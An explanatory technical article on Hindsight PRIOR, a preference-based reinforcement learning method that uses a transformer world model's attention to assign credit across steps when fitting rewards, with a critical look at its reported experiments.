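# Hindsight PRIOR: using a world model's attention to assign credit when learning rewards from preferences

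## Why is it hard to learn a reward from preferences between behaviours?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a person compares short pieces of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network learns the reward function from these comparisons, so nobody has to write it by hand. Hindsight PRIOR, which Verma and Metcalf (2024) introduced in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, is a PbRL method that aims to need fewer comparisons. It addresses the problem that a comparison records which piece of behaviour was better but not which moments made it better.

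Writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled PbRL up to deep neural networks, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would measure how well an egg is scrambled. Engineers can add sensors, such as accelerometers on a door or thermal cameras to detect pouring, but the agent may still find an unintended way to get a high reward. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) describe a simulated walker that reached the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. They taught it to walk on both legs with 200 human comparisons.

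Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, still call reward design a "central bottleneck" for robots that are meant to improve on their own. Learning from demonstrations is one way to avoid designing a reward, but it requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed robot with a non-human body. Far more people can tell which of two attempts looks better.

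### From comparisons to a reward function

A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, 50 steps long in most of the Hindsight PRIOR experiments. The judge compares two segments, typically shown as video clips of a second or two, and labels one as better or both as equally good. PbRL methods assume that the judge has a target reward function in mind, which the learned reward function should match.

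During training, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the agent's policy using the current learned reward. The system periodically picks pairs of segments from the agent's experience and asks for labels, usually favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree. It then refits the reward to all the labels collected so far before policy training resumes. On Verma and Metcalf's robot-arm tasks, the system collects between 10 and 50 labels every 5,000 steps. Spreading the questions over training matters because the agent reaches situations that the early labels didn't cover as it improves. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering labels during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

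To fit a reward to comparisons, one needs a formula that links the two. Let $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ be the learned reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The predicted return of a segment is the sum of these rewards over its steps. For segments A and B, the Bradley–Terry model turns the two returns into a probability that the judge prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

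The probability that one behaviour is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.73 when the first behaviour's return is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

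Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_{(A,B,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

The label $y$ has $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$ if the judge preferred A, the reverse if the judge preferred B, and $y_A = y_B = 1/2$ for a tie. The loss is small when the learned reward gives a high probability to the choices the judge made, and it grows quickly when the reward confidently predicts the wrong choice.

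The assumption that people judge segments by their summed reward is not fully accurate. *SP3O* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should reach a goal. A judge will prefer a segment in which the agent moves closer to the goal over one in which it moves away, even if the average distance is the same in both. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, on ambiguous pairs, most people chose the segment with the lower true return because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. The formula is still the usual choice, and Hindsight PRIOR uses it.

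### PEBBLE

The loop doesn't specify how the agent explores or how it reuses its experience. PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, specifies both, and much later work adopted its approach. Hindsight PRIOR and the methods that Verma and Metcalf compare it with (SURF, RUNE and MRN) all extend PEBBLE.

An untrained agent moves at random, and a judge has little basis for preferring one clip of random twitching to another. PEBBLE therefore has the agent explore without supervision before it asks for any labels. During this phase the agent earns an artificial reward for novelty, which rises with the distance between its current state and the nearest states in its memory. The first clips the judge compares then show varied and fairly coherent behaviour. Verma and Metcalf use a short exploration phase, with 1,000 steps of random actions followed by 9,000 steps of seeking novelty.

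After that, PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which means that the agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's fresh behaviour, because these work better when the reward function keeps changing. However, on-policy algorithms need much more experience.

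Reusing old experience creates a problem of its own, because each stored step keeps the reward the network gave it at the time, which goes out of date when the network is trained on the next batch of labels. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer whenever the reward network changes. When Lee and colleagues added the components one at a time on a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance a lot and exploration improved it further. On three locomotion tasks, with 1,400 labels per task, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than the same method trained on the true reward.

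### The credit assignment problem

PEBBLE makes better use of each label, but it keeps the same loss, which constrains only the sum of the predicted rewards over each segment. For example, suppose a robot is meant to open a door. In segment A it approaches, grasps the handle and pulls the door. In segment B it approaches and then hovers until the segment ends, so the judge prefers A.

Suppose one reward function, the pull reward, gives 1 for pulling and 0 for everything else. Another, the grasp reward, gives 1 for grasping and 0 for everything else. Under either one, A has a return of 1 and B a return of 0, so both predict the judge's choice with probability 0.73 and have a loss of 0.31. The label can't be used to choose between them, even though they train very different robots. Under the grasp reward, an agent does best by taking hold of the handle and never pulling, because every further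 step of holding earns another 1 and pulling earns nothing.

Working out which steps were responsible for a preference is the credit assignment problem. Fitting the reward to preferences does not solve it, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. With two segments of 50 steps, that one difference has to determine a hundred rewards. If each kind of step had its own adjustable reward, the slope of the loss would be $-(1 - P(A \succ B))$ for every step of the preferred segment, and equal and opposite for every step of the other. Starting from zero, training would raise the rewards for grasping and pulling the handle by the same amount, lower the reward for hovering, and leave the reward for approaching unchanged, because that step occurs in both segments. A real reward network shares its parameters across states, so it will not split the credit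 evenly, but the split will depend on how it happens to generalise.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured fairly directly how much this matters in practice. They learned a score for each step from comparisons of whole segments, then trained policies in two ways, weighting the data either by the total score of a segment or by the scores of single steps. With 500 labels on each of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the totals gave an average success rate of 78%, and the single-step scores gave 63% or 67%, depending on the network. With 50 labels, the totals gave 51–52% and the single-step scores 40–44%. Some of that gap arose because segments in the data tended to be good or bad throughout, and Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better where quality varies within a segment. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*,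 examined the learned rewards themselves on two simulated walking tasks. Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model bunched together in the middle of the range and matched the true ones poorly.

### More labels would help, but they are scarce

A well-chosen extra comparison can break the tie in the door example. Suppose that in segment C the robot approaches, grasps the handle and keeps holding it.

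| Segment | Return under the pull reward | Return under the grasp reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: approach, grasp, pull | 1 | 1 |
| B: approach, hover, hover | 0 | 0 |
| C: approach, grasp, keep holding | 0 | 2 |

If the judge now compares A with C and prefers A, the pull reward again gives this choice a probability of 0.73, while the grasp reward gives it only 0.27. The loss on this label is 0.31 for the pull reward and 1.31 for the grasp reward, so training moves the learned reward towards the pull reward. Each further label of this kind rules out more of the wrong rewards.

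*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons between behaviour fragments of every length determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided the judge errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. These comparisons must include single steps compared with an empty fragment. If the judge sees only complete runs from the starting state, some ambiguity remains even with infinite data. Some also remains if all segments have the same length, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs decision problems in which, for any fixed segment length, preferences based on summed reward do not guarantee a reward function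 with the right optimal policies. More labels therefore remove most of the ambiguity that matters in the door example, but only if they cover the right comparisons.

People need context to judge behaviour, so asking them to compare single steps works badly, even though it would avoid having to divide credit among steps. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing short clips takes people hardly longer than comparing single states and is significantly more helpful. Lee and colleagues also got better results from longer segments than from step-by-step feedback. But the longer a segment is, the harder it is to tell which of its steps led to the preference.

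Learning a reward therefore takes many labels, and people supply them slowly. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours per task. Verma and Metcalf's experiments use 100 to 10,000 labels per simulated task. At the contractors' pace, 10,000 labels would take eight to fourteen hours of uninterrupted judging. In these experiments, a program did the judging by comparing true returns. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also notes that a person making comparisons must assess twice as many clips as a person giving the same number of ratings, because each comparison involves two clips.

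Studies with physical robots use even fewer labels. Torne and colleagues collected between 239 and 325 compared pairs for each of their real-robot tasks. Their method takes several judgements per pair, and they wanted to compare it with a baseline that takes one overall judgement per pair but uses the same total number of labels. On one task, folding shorts, they gave up on matching the total because of the cost. People who most need a personalised robot may also tire soonest when judging it. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to compare ways in which an assistive robot might behave. Full coverage required 153 comparisons, but participants managed about 41 in the half hour allowed, and the researchers describe severe fatigue. That is a special case, but for many uses a few hundred labels is a realistic number to collect.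 Yang and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit with so few.

### The two hypotheses behind Hindsight PRIOR

If the labels don't determine which reward is right, the choice is arbitrary without further information. Verma and Metcalf propose to supply that information as a prior, a starting assumption about which steps deserve credit. They state two hypotheses. The first is that using the importance of states to guide the choice of reward will bring the learned reward closer to the target and reduce the number of labels needed. The second is that the important states are those that, in hindsight, predict what follows in the segment. The first might hold even if prediction turned out to be a poor way to find important states.

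Verma and Metcalf base their case for using prediction on psychological research on selective attention. They argue that a person evaluating a behaviour attends only to the parts needed to judge it. They assume that these are the parts that best summarise the behaviour, and that the best summary is the states from which one could predict the rest. All three steps are plausible, but each is a separate assumption about the person judging.

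To find such states, the method uses a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state from past states and actions. This training needs no labels from the judge, because the agent's stored experience records which state actually came next. The world model is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention weights are non-negative numbers that measure how much it draws on each earlier input when it makes a prediction. Hindsight PRIOR treats these weights as estimates of importance and uses them to divide a segment's predicted return among its steps, a technique known as return redistribution. An earlier method, Preference Transformer, also weights the steps of a segment, but it learns the weights from the preferences themselves.

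In the door example, gripping and pulling the handle help to predict where the door will be a moment later much more than hovering does. A world model's attention could therefore shift credit towards the handle. It may not give pulling more credit than gripping, since both help to predict what the door does next.

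## How does Hindsight PRIOR turn attention into a reward signal?

Hindsight PRIOR extends PEBBLE with a world model and an extra loss term for the reward network, and leaves the rest of PEBBLE's loop unchanged. The world model supplies one weight for each step of every labelled segment, and doesn't plan or choose actions. The reward network uses these weights only during training.

### The world model

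Verma and Metcalf adapted the Transformer-based World Model (TWM) from *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023). Robine and colleagues built TWM to learn Atari games from about two hours of play. In TWM, an encoder compresses each screen image into a short code, the latent state. A dynamics model uses the recent latent states, actions and rewards to predict the next latent state, the reward and a discount factor that marks the end of a game. The dynamics model uses Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Robine and colleagues trained their game-playing policy on imaginary play generated from these predictions.

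Hindsight PRIOR keeps only the prediction of the next latent state. Verma and Metcalf removed the reward and discount outputs because rewards are impractical to predict while the reward function is still being learned. They also stopped feeding rewards into the model. Robine and colleagues had found that reward inputs improved play in some games and made no difference in others. Each simulated robot's state is a list of numbers, so a small network with 32 outputs replaces the image encoder. Verma and Metcalf extended the model's history from 16 steps to 50, enough to hold a whole segment.

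The encoder trains only during the exploration phase, on the first 10,000 steps of experience, and then stays fixed. The dynamics model also starts training in this phase but continues to train every 2,000 steps on data from the agent's replay buffer. The system picks segments for the judge from the same buffer, so the world model needs no extra steps in the environment. A fixed encoder gives the dynamics model a stable code to predict. However, the encoder has learned only from early, mostly aimless behaviour, so it may be worse at representing situations that only a skilled agent reaches, such as a fully open door.

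### From attention to importance weights

Before each update of the reward network, the system passes every labelled segment through the world model, one state and action at a time. At the final step, the transformer predicts the state just after the segment, and the system records the attention weights used for this prediction.

Each layer of a transformer computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position so far. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. A softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of the information at these positions.

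States and actions enter the transformer separately, so each step of the segment has two weights. Hindsight PRIOR adds them together and averages over the $L$ layers:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( w^{\,l}_{s_t} + w^{\,l}_{a_t} \right)$$

Here $w^{\,l}_{s_t}$ and $w^{\,l}_{a_t}$ are the weights that layer $l$ puts on the state and the action of step $t$. The result, $\alpha_t$, is the estimated importance of the step, and the importances of all steps in a segment sum to 1.

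Averaging is a rough way to trace a prediction back to its inputs. In the upper layers, each position already contains information that the lower layers gathered from other positions, so a weight on position 10 partly reflects other steps. Robine and colleagues made their own attention maps with attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers.

### Return redistribution

Verma and Metcalf use $\alpha$ to divide up the segment's return rather than as the target for the rewards, because a moment can be important for prediction without being valuable to the judge. For example, the moment when a robot drops a glass may be very informative about what happens next, but it should not earn a high reward.

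Hindsight PRIOR takes the idea of return redistribution from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which developed it for tasks where the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. In one of its examples, a person who repairs and sells pocket watches has to decide whether a brand is worth repairing before knowing the costs of repair and delivery. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return at every point in an episode. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes the reward for each step as the change in this prediction from the previous step, multiplied by a scaling factor. If the predicted profit jumps from 0 to 10 when the repairer accepts a watch, that decision gets a reward of 10, even though the money arrives much later. The changes add up to the return of the whole episode.

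Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing reward within episodes doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as every episode keeps the same total return. This holds even for a poor redistribution, but a good one makes learning much faster.

This guarantee does not apply to Hindsight PRIOR. RUDDER redistributes the return the environment actually gave, whereas Hindsight PRIOR redistributes the return predicted by a reward network that is still learning and may be wrong. RUDDER also credits a step for changing the predicted return, while Hindsight PRIOR credits it for helping to predict the next state, which may have nothing to do with the task.

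### The loss

Let $\hat G$ be the predicted return of a segment with $T$ steps. The target for each step is its share of this return, $\alpha_t \hat G$. The auxiliary loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted rewards and their targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{prior} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \hat r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha_t \hat G \right)^2$$

The reward network minimises this together with the cross-entropy loss on the labels:

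$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{prior}$$

Suppose a robot approaches a door, grasps the handle, pulls and then stands still. The reward network currently predicts a reward of 0.2 for each of the four steps, which gives a return of 0.8, and the world model puts most of its attention on the grasp.

| Step | Predicted reward | Importance α | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
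| Approach | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0144 |
| Grasp | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.0784 |
| Pull | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| Stand still | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.0144 |

The auxiliary loss is the average of the last column, 0.0272. The targets also sum to 0.8, so if the network matched them exactly, the segment's return and the predicted preference would stay the same. The auxiliary loss can therefore help select among reward functions that explain the labels equally well. In this example, though, it would favour one that gives a higher reward for grasping than for pulling.

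The constant $\lambda$ is meant to bring the two losses to the same scale. Verma and Metcalf set it to 1,000 for MetaWorld, which has simulated robot-arm tasks, and to 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite, which has simulated bodies to balance and move. In the example, the auxiliary term would be 27.2 with the first setting and 0.136 with the second. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 when the network gives both segments the same return, so with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the two terms are similar in size only when the mean squared difference is below about a thousandth.

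### What follows from the formula

Verma and Metcalf do not derive the following properties, but they follow directly from the loss.

Because attention weights are never negative, every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's predicted return. This works well when a segment is good or bad throughout, but badly when it contains one good and one bad key moment. In the first case, if the return in the example were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the grasp would have a target of −0.48 and be assigned most of the blame. For the second case, suppose the robot opens the door, for a reward of 1, and knocks over a glass, for a reward of −0.6, and nothing else matters. The return is 0.4, and if the two moments are equally important, each has a target of 0.2. The auxiliary loss then pulls the reward for knocking over the glass toward 0.2. If the two rewards cancelled exactly, every target in the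 segment would be zero, however important the moments were.

The labels can still correct this, since the targets only influence the rewards. The DeepMind Control tasks are a poor test of the problem because they contain no penalties. According to *dm_control* (2020), all rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1, except in one family of tasks that Verma and Metcalf did not use.

The auxiliary loss is also not enough to learn a task on its own. If every reward is zero, the return and all the targets are zero, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero for any other rewards proportional to $\alpha$, including negative ones. It constrains how a segment's return is spread over its steps, but the information about whether the segment was good has to come from the labels. Consistent with this, Verma and Metcalf found that the agent learned nothing when they made $\lambda$ very large.

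The targets depend on the predicted return, and therefore on the reward network, but the paper's equations don't specify whether training treats them as constants. If it does, the loss pushes some rewards up and others down by the same total amount. In the example, it raises the reward for grasping and lowers those for approaching, pulling and standing still. The return would stay at 0.8 if each step's reward could be adjusted independently.

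If the gradient also passes through the targets, training can also lower the loss by shrinking every reward, since halving them all cuts the loss to a quarter. The slopes for the four rewards then sum to 0.272 instead of zero, so training shrinks the return while reshaping the rewards. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this shrinking because lowering it requires a gap between the returns of better and worse segments. With a large $\lambda$, however, whether the gradient passes through the targets could matter a good deal.

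### The 2022 version

The method first appeared in a short paper by Verma and Metcalf (2022), *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, which Apple (2022) lists as accepted at a NeurIPS workshop on human-in-the-loop learning. That paper already used attention from a model that predicts states, but it defined important states as those the agent visits often. It assumed that attention on a state reflects how often that state occurs together with the state to be predicted. Hindsight PRIOR instead defines important states as those that summarise a behaviour. The two definitions can pick out different states, since a robot may spend most of a segment moving towards a handle and only a moment grasping it.

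The 2022 loss also had a different form. It used a softmax to turn a segment's predicted rewards into proportions, then penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far they were from the attention weights. This pushes the predicted reward up wherever attention is high, even in a bad segment. When the predicted return is negative, return redistribution avoids this problem by giving high-attention steps the most negative targets.

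The workshop version used a second prior to handle bad segments. A separate network took both segments of a pair as input and learned to predict the judge's label. The method then measured how strongly each step affected this prediction and assigned the steps of the rejected segment only negative or zero scores. This was meant to avoid rewarding ordinary steps in a segment that the judge preferred only because something went wrong in the other one. The 2024 method has no such component and estimates importance for each segment separately.

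Both priors could also work on symbols, such as "at the top edge" or "at the bottom right corner", instead of the agent's raw observations. Verma and Metcalf expected this to help because people tend to reason in these terms. Someone has to provide the symbols, however, and the later version doesn't use them.

In a test on an 8-by-8 grid, the agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. For each comparison, a program chose the segment that was closer to the goal on average. With 40 comparisons of eight-step segments, Hindsight PRIOR learned a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. Both methods failed with segments of three or five steps.

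A follow-up test suggests that PEBBLE's main problem was the overall level of its rewards. It had learned to give lower rewards to cells further from the goal, but every reward was positive, so the agent could gain by wandering instead of finishing. When Verma and Metcalf forced all rewards to be negative, both methods found the optimal policy. Hindsight PRIOR still recovered the shape of the reward better, with a distance from the true reward of 0.54, compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE.

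It is unclear why the priors would have corrected the reward level. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the softmax or, when segments are the same length, the predicted preference, so none of the three losses directly favours negative rewards. The difference may have come from chance in how the network trained, so the drop from 96 comparisons to 40 is weak evidence that better credit assignment reduced the number needed.

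### Do people judge by the moments that predict what comes next?

The method depends on the world model attending to the same moments that decide a person's preference. The psychological research on selective attention does not show that people judge by the moments a transformer uses to predict the next state.

Verma and Metcalf's most direct evidence is an attention map from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. As the character tries to jump from a platform to a rope, the world model puts weight on the earlier states in which the character launches itself. A person would probably also see the launch as the decisive moment. Verma and Metcalf also examined two MetaWorld tasks, opening a window and opening a door, and report that the important states overlapped considerably with the task. They inspected selected examples by eye and did not compare the weights with where people look or what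 people say they based their judgments on.

Robine and colleagues give another encouraging example, from the game *Freeway*. When a car hits the player's character and pushes it back, their model puts more weight than average on past states and rewards, which suggests that attention can change at an important event. They also found that cutting the history from 16 steps to four lowered scores on the games they tested, so older steps help with prediction in Atari.

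In many robot simulations, such as those in the DeepMind Control Suite, the next state depends only on the current state and action. According to *dm_control*, a single standard observation is enough to recover the full state in every task except one deliberately difficult variant. A perfect world model could therefore predict the next state from the last step of the segment alone. If it did, $\alpha$ would be 1 for the last step and 0 for the others, and the last step would get the credit for the whole return. In these games, a single image often leaves out how a movement began, so attention to earlier steps, such as the launch of a jump, is more useful.

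In practice the model is imperfect, and earlier states may help it make up for details the encoder lost. Verma and Metcalf argue from their attention maps that the model uses the history even where the current state would be enough. But if the earlier states are redundant, many patterns of attention can produce equally good predictions, and nothing in the training favours the pattern that matches a person's judgement.

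RUDDER has a similar problem, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. When later states show what earlier actions achieved, a network can predict the return from those states alone, and the actions that earned the reward get no credit. In the door example, the model can predict the door's next position from the half-open door, without attending to the grasp that made the opening possible.

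Hindsight PRIOR makes this worse by reading the attention only at the end of the segment, when the model predicts the single state that follows. A grasp at step 10 may have been essential for predicting steps 11 to 20, but that does not count towards its weight when the attention is read at step 50.

Published attention maps partly support the worry about recent steps. In an example from the game *Assault*, Robine and colleagues found that much of the weight fell on the current action and the last three states. Two large past rewards also got high attention, but Hindsight PRIOR's world model does not receive rewards. The average maps varied between games, so the pattern may not hold for robot tasks.

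In *Learning to Focus*, De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025) describe the opposite problem. They argue that standard attention in world models spreads its weight too evenly over the past, because agents have too little data to learn which few moments matter. They changed the attention so that each part of the transformer could favour steps at a particular distance in the past. This raised the average score on 26 Atari games, measured relative to human players, from 0.13 to 0.23. The evidence is indirect, because better play does not show which moments the original model had missed. They also did not test robot control. If attention were completely even, every target would equal the segment's average reward, and the prior would no longer pick out any moments.

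The world model never receives the preference labels, so even if it reliably found the turning points of a behaviour, the weights $\alpha$ would be the same for every judge. One person may care whether the robot opens the door, and another whether it keeps its arm clear of people nearby, so they would label the same segments differently. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important. They expect attention only to pick out "critical events", not to match a person's reward function, and they leave a comparison with the states people focus on to future work.

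## How much feedback does it save, and what produces the gain?

Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with four other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, giving every method the same number of labels on a given task. Hindsight PRIOR had the best average score on both groups of tasks, though its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the headline figures. It is harder to tell how many labels the method saves, because the experiments did not vary the number of labels.

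### The experiments

Six of the tasks come from MetaWorld: opening a window, a door and a drawer, unlocking a door, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole. The other three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, are making a two-legged body walk, a cheetah-like body run and a four-legged body walk.

In all the experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of people, using each task's hand-coded reward function as its target reward. Because the target reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well an agent performs against it. Verma and Metcalf trained each method five times per task, with different random seeds.

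One of the rivals is PEBBLE itself, and the other three each add something to it:

- SURF creates extra labels without asking the judge. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward network label further pairs of segments itself, but use only the labels it is at least 99% sure of. They also trim segments by a few steps at random and keep the original label, since a judge would probably still prefer the same one.
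- RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the agent a bonus for reaching situations where several copies of the reward network disagree.
- MRN, from *Meta-Reward-Net*, adjusts the reward network so that the agent's Q-function, its estimate of future reward, performs better on the preference labels.

Verma and Metcalf copied their label budgets and schedules from Park and colleagues. Eight of the nine tasks also appear in *SURF*, and the ninth, unlocking a door, replaced a hammering task.

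### The scores

Verma and Metcalf summarise each training run with a normalised score. At each point in training, they divide the agent's performance by that of a reference agent, which SAC trained directly on the target reward. They then average this ratio over the $N$ steps of the run:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\text{performance of the PbRL agent at step } t}{\text{performance of the reference agent at step } t}$$

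Performance means the success rate on MetaWorld and the return under the target reward on the Control tasks. The score covers the whole run, so fast learning and a good final result both raise it. For example, if the reference agent succeeds from the start, an agent that fails for the first half of the run and always succeeds afterwards would score 0.5, the same as one that succeeds half of the time throughout.

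| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-open | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Door-open | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Drawer-open | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sweep-into | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Button-press | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door-unlock | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| **MetaWorld average** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
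| Walker-walk | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| **Control average** | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

In their abstract, Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR recovers 20% more reward on MetaWorld and 15% more on the Control tasks. These figures match its lead over the mean score of the four rivals, which is 0.55 on MetaWorld and 0.51 on the Control tasks. Against the best rival, the lead is about 18% on MetaWorld and 7% on the Control tasks. The MetaWorld lead may be nearer 15%, because SURF's six scores average 0.57 rather than the published 0.56. The MetaWorld figures are also success rates, not reward.

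Hindsight PRIOR's lead varies considerably between tasks. It beats the next-best method by 0.10 on window-open but by only 0.02 on button-press. PEBBLE is ahead by 0.01 on quadruped-walk, which is too little to matter. SURF leads by 0.06 on walker-walk, although Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the others on every task.

The walker-walk result comes from only 100 labels, the smallest budget in the study. Park and colleagues had found on the same task that SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. When labels are very scarce, creating extra ones may therefore help more than guiding credit assignment, though this evidence comes from a single task.

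Verma and Metcalf report that Hindsight PRIOR's lead over every rival is statistically significant on both groups of tasks. They used a paired t-test, which compares two methods across matched results. Their p-values are consistent with eight pairs for MetaWorld and nine for the Control tasks, but their tables list only six MetaWorld tasks and three Control tasks. They do not explain what the pairs were.

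The same test on the scores in the table gives p-values between 0.002 and 0.014 for MetaWorld, so the advantage there is significant. For the Control tasks, the p-values range from 0.06 to 0.64. The lead there is not significant over any rival method because three tasks are too few. The variances that Verma and Metcalf report beside the averages match the spread between tasks, so they don't measure how much results varied between seeds.

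### Does it need half the feedback?

Verma and Metcalf state that Hindsight PRIOR reaches a success rate of at least 80% on MetaWorld with "as little as half the amount of feedback". In another version of the abstract, they omit "as little as" and give the figure as half the data the other methods need.

A direct test of how much feedback a method saves would train each method with several label budgets and find the smallest budget each one needs. Park and colleagues tested budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels on walker-walk, and SURF beat PEBBLE at each one. Verma and Metcalf used one budget per task and estimated the saving from the learning curves. New labels arrive at fixed intervals during training, so an agent that reaches a given success rate earlier may have used fewer labels by then.

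Their example is door-open, where Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps. They give about 550,000 steps for comparison, without naming the rival. On MetaWorld, the system asks for labels every 5,000 steps until the budget runs out, and Verma and Metcalf list four combinations of total budget and labels per round. The number of labels saved on door-open depends on which combination applied:

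| Total budget | Labels per round | Labelling ends near step | Labels by step 350,000 | Labels by step 550,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 200,000 | 400 | 400 | none |
| 2,000 | 25 | 400,000 | 1,750 | 2,000 | 12.5% |
| 4,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 | 36% |

None of these schedules saves half the feedback. The gap may have been wider at 80% success, the level in the claim, but Verma and Metcalf do not say which task or competing method the claim is based on.

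Reaching a goal in fewer steps saves training time but no feedback once the labels have run out. Park and colleagues used 400 labels on window-open, so labelling ended near step 200,000 if the schedule was the same. Verma and Metcalf report a different kind of gain on this task, where Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success compared with 80%. A higher success rate from the same 400 labels is useful, but it doesn't show how many labels Hindsight PRIOR would have needed to reach 80%.

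Hindsight PRIOR doesn't name the rival on window-open either. In Park and colleagues' experiments, SURF with 400 labels matched the agent trained on the true reward on this task. If the 80% was the best result of any rival, SURF did worse in the new experiments than in the original ones.

Labelling also ends early on the Control tasks. The system requests labels ten times, every 20,000 steps for the walker and the cheetah and every 30,000 for the quadruped, so the labels run out near step 200,000 or 300,000 in runs that last 500,000 or a million steps. Verma and Metcalf give an interval of 5,000 steps for every task in their main text, but their walker-walk example, with 10 labels at step 30,000 and 20 at step 50,000, fits the 20,000-step interval.

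An agent might learn faster because it needs fewer labels or because its reward function lets it learn the task in fewer steps. The learning curves don't separate these explanations, even while labels are still arriving. In the second case, a competing method with the same labels would catch up given more training time. Training both methods on smaller label budgets until they stop improving would separate the two.

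### Wrong labels

People sometimes pick the wrong segment. To imitate this, Verma and Metcalf made the program give the wrong answer on 10%, 20% or 40% of the pairs in the window-open task. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate. With 20% wrong labels, it did better than PEBBLE did with none.

Window-open is a favourable task for this test because Hindsight PRIOR already leads PEBBLE by 0.55 to 0.40 when all the labels are correct. Wrong labels could reduce its performance by as much as PEBBLE's and it would still be ahead. The result therefore shows that Hindsight PRIOR keeps its lead despite random errors on this task, but it is weaker evidence for Verma and Metcalf's suggestion that credit assignment makes learning more robust. They did not run the noise test on the other tasks or with the other three methods.

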